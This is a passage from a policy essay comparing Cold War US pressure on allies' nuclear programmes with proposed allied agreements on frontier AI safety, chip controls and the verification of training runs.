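Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany was interested in having its own bomb even though it had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil that German soldiers could physically reach.

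*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) argues that American pressure had at best an indirect influence on West Germany's decision. The United States first tried to satisfy West Germany with the Multilateral Force, a proposed nuclear fleet with crews from several NATO countries. Britain and France disliked the plan, other allies lost interest, and eventually only West Germany supported it. The Johnson administration quietly dropped it by early 1965, which damaged West German trust in the American security guarantee just when the United States needed that trust.

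The United States also wanted money from West Germany. Its six divisions there were costing it about $675 million a year in foreign exchange by 1963, and it wanted the West Germans to spend as much on American weapons. In January 1963 President Kennedy told his advisers to be ready to reduce the troops quickly. The press found out, and the West German government protested. That October Secretary of State Dean Rusk privately told the West German defence minister that keeping the divisions there depended on the payments. The next day he publicly promised that they would stay as long as they were needed. The Americans were already using West Germany's real fear of abandonment to sell it arms.

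The pressure did have some effect. In 1963 West Germany signed the treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests, mainly for the sake of the alliance. The concession was small because West Germany had no nuclear weapons to test. It worried more that the treaty would lead other countries to recognise East Germany.

The harder decision was whether to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. West Germany refused to sign when the treaty opened in July 1968. It signed in November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor and began seeking better relations with the Soviet bloc. The country still needed American troops about as much as it had in 1968, but it had a different government. This favours Lanoszka's account of the decision to sign, although Gerzhoy may still be right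 that American threats made earlier chancellors more cautious.

#### South Korea

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began after an American troop withdrawal. President Park Chung-hee had sent more than two divisions to fight in Vietnam, partly because he believed this would keep American troops in Korea. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in Korea anyway, which would cut the force from 61,000 to 40,000. That August Vice President Spiro Agnew told reporters in Seoul that all the troops would be gone within five years. The same month, Park's government set up two agencies that later oversaw the weapons work.

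American nuclear weapons stayed in South Korea throughout. Lanoszka concludes that allies judge a guarantee largely by the number of American soldiers on the ground, because those soldiers can fight a conventional war and their deaths would draw the United States into it.

The American embassy reported South Korea's nuclear weapons programme to Washington in December 1974. The Ford administration reassured South Korea about its defence while putting pressure on its economy and nuclear industry, which depended on American loans and technology. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. In early 1976 it cancelled the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. Later that year Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that Washington would review its whole relationship with Seoul if the weapons work continued. That came close to a threat of abandonment,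 but South Korea had already made its main concessions.

Lanoszka accepts that American coercion largely worked on South Korea, though it was an easy target with a young nuclear programme. But nuclear fears revived in 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving his country the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. South Korea already had one, but a guarantee can't do much to restrain officials who don't know it exists.

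Carter gave up the plan, but South Korea kept violating the inspection rules into the early 1980s. The government admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982.

#### Taiwan

In 1976 and 1977, American officials pressed Taiwan to stop similar work. Taiwan promised not to separate plutonium, and the United States could threaten the fuel supply for Taiwan's nuclear power stations if it broke the promise. The American defence treaty ended soon afterwards, and Taiwanese scientists resumed some of the work.

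In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States. He had been informing the CIA for years. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor, and Taiwan did.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been visiting Taiwan's reactors all along, but a spy provided the decisive evidence. Taiwan's concession was at least easy to verify, because a closed reactor makes no plutonium and would be hard to restart in secret.

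#### Counting the cases

Gerzhoy counts 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts about 30 countries that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Five of NATO's 14 members had considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the Warsaw Pact's seven.

Countries usually get American guarantees because they are in danger, and countries in danger are more likely to want a bomb. These figures can therefore make guarantees look useless or harmful even when they work. Without American protection, Germany and South Korea would have had stronger reasons to build a bomb. In a statistical study, Bleek and Lorber (2014) concluded that guarantees do make nuclear programmes less likely. The raw counts still show that protection often failed to remove an ally's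 interest in a bomb, even if many of these allies later gave up.

Miller's research suggests another reason why allies started programmes that Washington would oppose. The United States had no reputation for punishing such programmes before the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected much pressure. Washington has no reputation for enforcing AI safety rules on allies either, so the first ally it threatened might well not believe the threat.

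Lanoszka's main lesson is that an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier to prevent than to reverse. For AI, this suggests agreeing on rules before more allies have their own frontier developers. The worldwide shutdown of two American models in June 2026 has made that harder by persuading several governments that they need such developers.

### Why AI is a harder case

The United States kept its own nuclear weapons, so its allies' restraint required little sacrifice from it and preserved its advantage. An AI agreement on the same terms would have allies give up training frontier models and rely on American ones. That would reduce the number of developers to watch, but it would not limit the American companies that train most of the models. Washington was restraining its allies in the nuclear cases, so those cases provide very little evidence about how allies could get it to accept limits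 on itself.

The United States accepted limits on its own nuclear weapons mainly in agreements with the Soviet Union. The first, the 1963 test ban, came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also came only after the worst confrontation had passed.

American protection was also a reasonable substitute for nuclear weapons. West Germany wanted them to deter a Soviet attack, and American weapons could do that. But a security guarantee does not replace what a country gives up by restricting its AI developers, such as AI that can design drugs or write software. Access to American models is a better substitute, as long as Washington does not interrupt it.

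Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while companies control frontier AI. Zelikow and colleagues think old arms-control treaties are therefore a poor template, because governments have not yet settled their relationships with the companies. A president could promise allies that American developers would pass certain tests and then find that no law let him require them to.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear fuel. Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel rods and seal the store where they are kept. A large data centre is just as visible from outside as a reactor, but the chips that answer customers' questions can train an undeclared model later the same day. A thief can also copy a finished model without removing anything.

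Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful about the comparison because AI's supply chain has so few manufacturers. Each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Governments could therefore control AI chips, the main ingredient of frontier AI, more tightly than they ever controlled nuclear equipment. This helps only while the best models need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case.

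### Proposals for an allied arrangement

#### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Allies would adopt matching export controls and would not sell China products that American companies were barred from selling there. The plan suggested that the United States respond to refusals with extraterritorial controls and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with a third one.

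This plan mostly aims to sell technology to allies and deny it to China. It includes American government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, but it gives allies no say over those tests and no promise that American developers will have to pass them.

#### Belfield's chips agreement and allied partnership

Belfield's proposal is much closer to an exchange of benefits for self-restraint, and Belfield expects it to take years or decades. Governments would start with domestic rules. Companies planning a training run above a set amount of computing power, initially 10²⁶ operations, would have to notify their government, protect the model, report on their data centres and share their test results. Regulators could later require approval before training or release.

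An International AI Agency would then monitor whether each country was enforcing such rules, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear programmes. It would also promote research and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start by giving each chip an identification number and a registry entry, then add random audits and later perhaps security features built into the chips.

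Taiwan's security relationship with the United States would make the safety agreement harder to enforce if the United States failed certification. Taiwan would then have to stop TSMC from sending advanced chips to American companies. It is hard to imagine Taiwan doing this to the only country likely to help it against an invasion.

Belfield also proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. It would begin as a pilot, attract more investment if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the members' separate frontier projects. On the trends Belfield used, the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment by 2030, which few companies or governments could afford alone.

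Belfield's partnership comes closest to solving the problem of the unrestrained protector, because allies inside a joint project could see what the Americans were doing. But it would require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to give up their main business to a public body, when they can evidently still raise enough money without one.

#### Zelikow and colleagues' coalition defence

Zelikow and colleagues worry about a different danger, that hostile governments or criminals will use advanced AI in ways democracies are unprepared for. They propose that a small circle of countries study this danger, building on the cooperation between the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members would deliberately develop dangerous abilities in some models to learn what an enemy could do, then work on countermeasures. This work would need very tight security, so even the other Five Eyes countries would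 not automatically become members.

The small circle would leave the regulation of companies to national governments. Safety rules would be part of a wider circle, an AI Compute Suppliers' Group of the countries that dominate the hardware supply chain. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accept safeguards on their domestic AI activities. Export controls on hardware might enforce the deal. The model is President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to use it for weapons.

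The authors think this idea is worth studying but do not endorse it, because governments had not yet worked out their relations with the companies. Atoms for Peace is also a worrying model, because civilian nuclear help can give a country much of the knowledge it needs for a weapons programme.

#### What the AI companies asked for at the G7

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Group of Seven (G7) summit in Evian, the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch with the national leaders. The press was not in the room, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed remarks by three of those present.

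Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide expert, impartial analysis of risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the leaders not to "splinter" over advanced AI, meaning that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments. All three wanted democracies to cooperate, but in the remarks Axios published, only Hassabis gave the United States the leading role.

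OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that the United States would lead the process and that common standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). If he is right, allies would accept common safety standards and get more reliable access to American AI in return.

Lehane's account comes from a company that wants to keep its foreign customers, and President Trump told reporters only that the meeting was excellent and that "we have to be careful". The leaders' joint statement was also more modest, setting out useful work but nothing close to a standards body. They promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news'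 *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

European leaders also argued for access for reasons that had little to do with defence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely, according to The National. For example, an American bank with a European partner is exposed to flaws in that partner's software, and would be even without NATO.

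Canada was meanwhile preparing in case access failed. Earlier in June, it had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

| Proposal | What members would give | What they would get | Military protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Export controls that match American ones, and a market for American AI | American chips, models and software | Not part of the exchange |
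| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Certified regulation of their own developers | The right to import advanced chips | Not part of the exchange |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Investment and, eventually, their separate frontier projects | A share in jointly trained models | No new promise, though the members would be American allies |
| Zelikow and colleagues' small circle | Experts, secrets and strict security | Threat assessments and countermeasures | Joint defence against AI threats, but no promise to fight |
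| The companies' G7 proposals | Common testing standards | More reliable access to American models | Not part of the exchange |

These proposals use chips, models and knowledge as rewards, much as the Ford administration used loans and reactor technology in South Korea. None of them includes suspending a defence treaty over a missed safety test.

### China outside the agreement

All these arrangements would begin without China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Critics can reasonably ask why democracies should slow themselves down with rules that their main rival can ignore, and the answer depends on the rule.

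Protecting model weights is worthwhile regardless of what China does, since Chinese intelligence services are among the most likely thieves. An ally that leaves weights unprotected also puts everyone else at risk, because a thief needs only one copy.

Testing before release delays each model, but the delays don't accumulate. Suppose the allies are six months ahead and a test takes one month. If developers keep working on their next model during the test, the public gets each model a month late, but the allies' lead in the laboratory stays at about six months.

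A lasting limit on training, by contrast, would need China's agreement. If the allies stop at a certain level and China continues, a six-month lead will be gone in about six months, and the allies will then have to abandon the limit or fall behind. They could still use the pause to make their models safer.

Zelikow and colleagues would keep China out of the small circle but welcome it into the suppliers' group if it created its own safety institute. They point out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, includes allies that cooperate much more closely with one another on nuclear defence. China already takes part in the international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage of the allied partnership, after the members have merged their projects.

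The nuclear record supports bringing in the rival, perhaps sooner than Belfield suggests. American and Soviet negotiators made their breakthrough on the NPT between 24 and 30 September 1966, according to a summary of Khalessi's account in *No state left behind*. Once both sides had agreed that countries without nuclear weapons, West Germany in particular, should not control any, they could write the treaty's first two articles in a way that preserved NATO's existing arrangements. The Soviet Union later refused to ratify the treaty until West Germany had signed it. West Germany's promise of restraint, the most important one the United States got from an ally, was therefore also part of a deal with the Soviet Union.

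Lanoszka concludes that the United States could not have both that deal and the alliance's proposed Multilateral Force, because the Soviet Union had come to reject any treaty that allowed that kind of nuclear sharing. An allied AI project could be given up for a treaty in the same way. If Japan and Britain ended their own frontier programmes to join one, and it was then closed because China demanded this as a condition of a wider agreement, they would be left with neither. They would have good reason to ask for a veto over any such agreement before they joined.

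### An unwilling protector

The United States has also been an inconsistent supporter of safety rules. Part of Belfield's plan built on an order by President Biden that required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

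Vance had earlier suggested using American protection as leverage against European regulation. In September 2024, when he was a candidate for vice president, he discussed a European official's warning to Elon Musk about content on Musk's platform X. He told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that if NATO wanted continued American support, Europeans should respect free speech. His remark did not become a formal condition of American protection. But the United States could just as easily make the same demand about AI, and it has already paused a technology agreement with Britain partly over British taxes on technology companies.

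The administration has since become more willing to intervene, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Axios attributes the change of tone to the abilities of recent models. More frightening models could push a future administration further. American companies also now say they want common standards, and Altman told the G7 leaders, "No single lab should be making the decisions."

But Altman also said that OpenAI would be governed by American law. A company's support for an international standard does not require the US government to adopt it, and an executive order can end as quickly as Biden's did. Allies would get a firmer commitment if Congress put the American side of the agreement into law, as it did with the penalties for allies in the 1950s.

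European governments can also influence American developers because these companies want to sell in Europe. The EU's AI Act already places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based, and the EU did this without linking the rules to NATO. Europe's large market helps it in negotiations over safety rules, but it needs American troops for its defence. If it tied safety rules to defence, Washington could ask for weaker rules in exchange for keeping its troops there, so keeping the two subjects apart looks safer, at least for Europe.

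Japan and South Korea have smaller markets and depend more on American protection, so they have less to gain from negotiating separately. But they make parts of the supply chain that American developers cannot easily replace. If Washington ever wanted their help enforcing safety rules on others, they could first ask to see the test results for American models.

### Checking what developers do

Even willing governments would have trouble proving that they were keeping such an agreement. How much trouble depends on what they had promised.

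The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. An Nvidia H100 chip working at about 40 percent of its top speed performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 such chips a little over three months. A university could not hide that many chips, but a large cloud company could hide the run among its ordinary work. The AI Diffusion Framework's cap of about 50,000 chips for a middle-tier country would not have prevented such a run, since 50,000 chips could finish it in about two months.

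Belfield describes a possible check that Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

Random checks can detect the secret use of even a small share of chips. If a company were secretly using 5 percent of its chips, the chance that an auditor would miss all of them in 100 random challenges is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But a chip may also be slow to answer because it is serving customers, so the auditor would need accurate records of what each chip was supposed to be doing. The method also covers only registered chips. A government that wanted to cheat would use unregistered ones, and the smuggling of AI chips shows that large numbers can go untracked.

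Security is harder to check. An inspector can examine locks, staff vetting and network design, but a theft may leave no trace, so a country could pass every inspection even though its models had been stolen. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. Zelikow and colleagues cite RAND's view that companies would need significant government help to reach the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

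Testing is the hardest to judge because a good result may mean that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough. Skilled testers therefore matter, but Zelikow and colleagues warned that most of the expertise was inside the companies. They wanted public institutes that were at least good enough to judge the companies' work, because companies "should not grade their own homework", but they did not expect governments to repeat every test.

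Supporters of an agreement can reply that nuclear inspections were imperfect too. Inspectors missed South Korea's plutonium experiment for about two decades, and the United States needed a spy to expose Taiwan's programme. The nuclear agreements survived because the cheating was small and the United States had intelligence services to supplement the inspectors. It could also impose penalties much milder than abandoning an ally. An AI agreement could start with chip registries and joint testing, and postpone limits on training until they could be checked reliably.

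The United States could probably monitor its allies fairly well, since they use American chips and cloud services and it has large intelligence agencies. Its allies are much less able to monitor American developers. Britain has the most experienced testing institute among them, but Washington's reversals over the institute's access in autumn 2026 showed how much it depends on American goodwill. An agreement that bound both sides would have to give allied testers a right of access that the White House could not suspend with a phone call.
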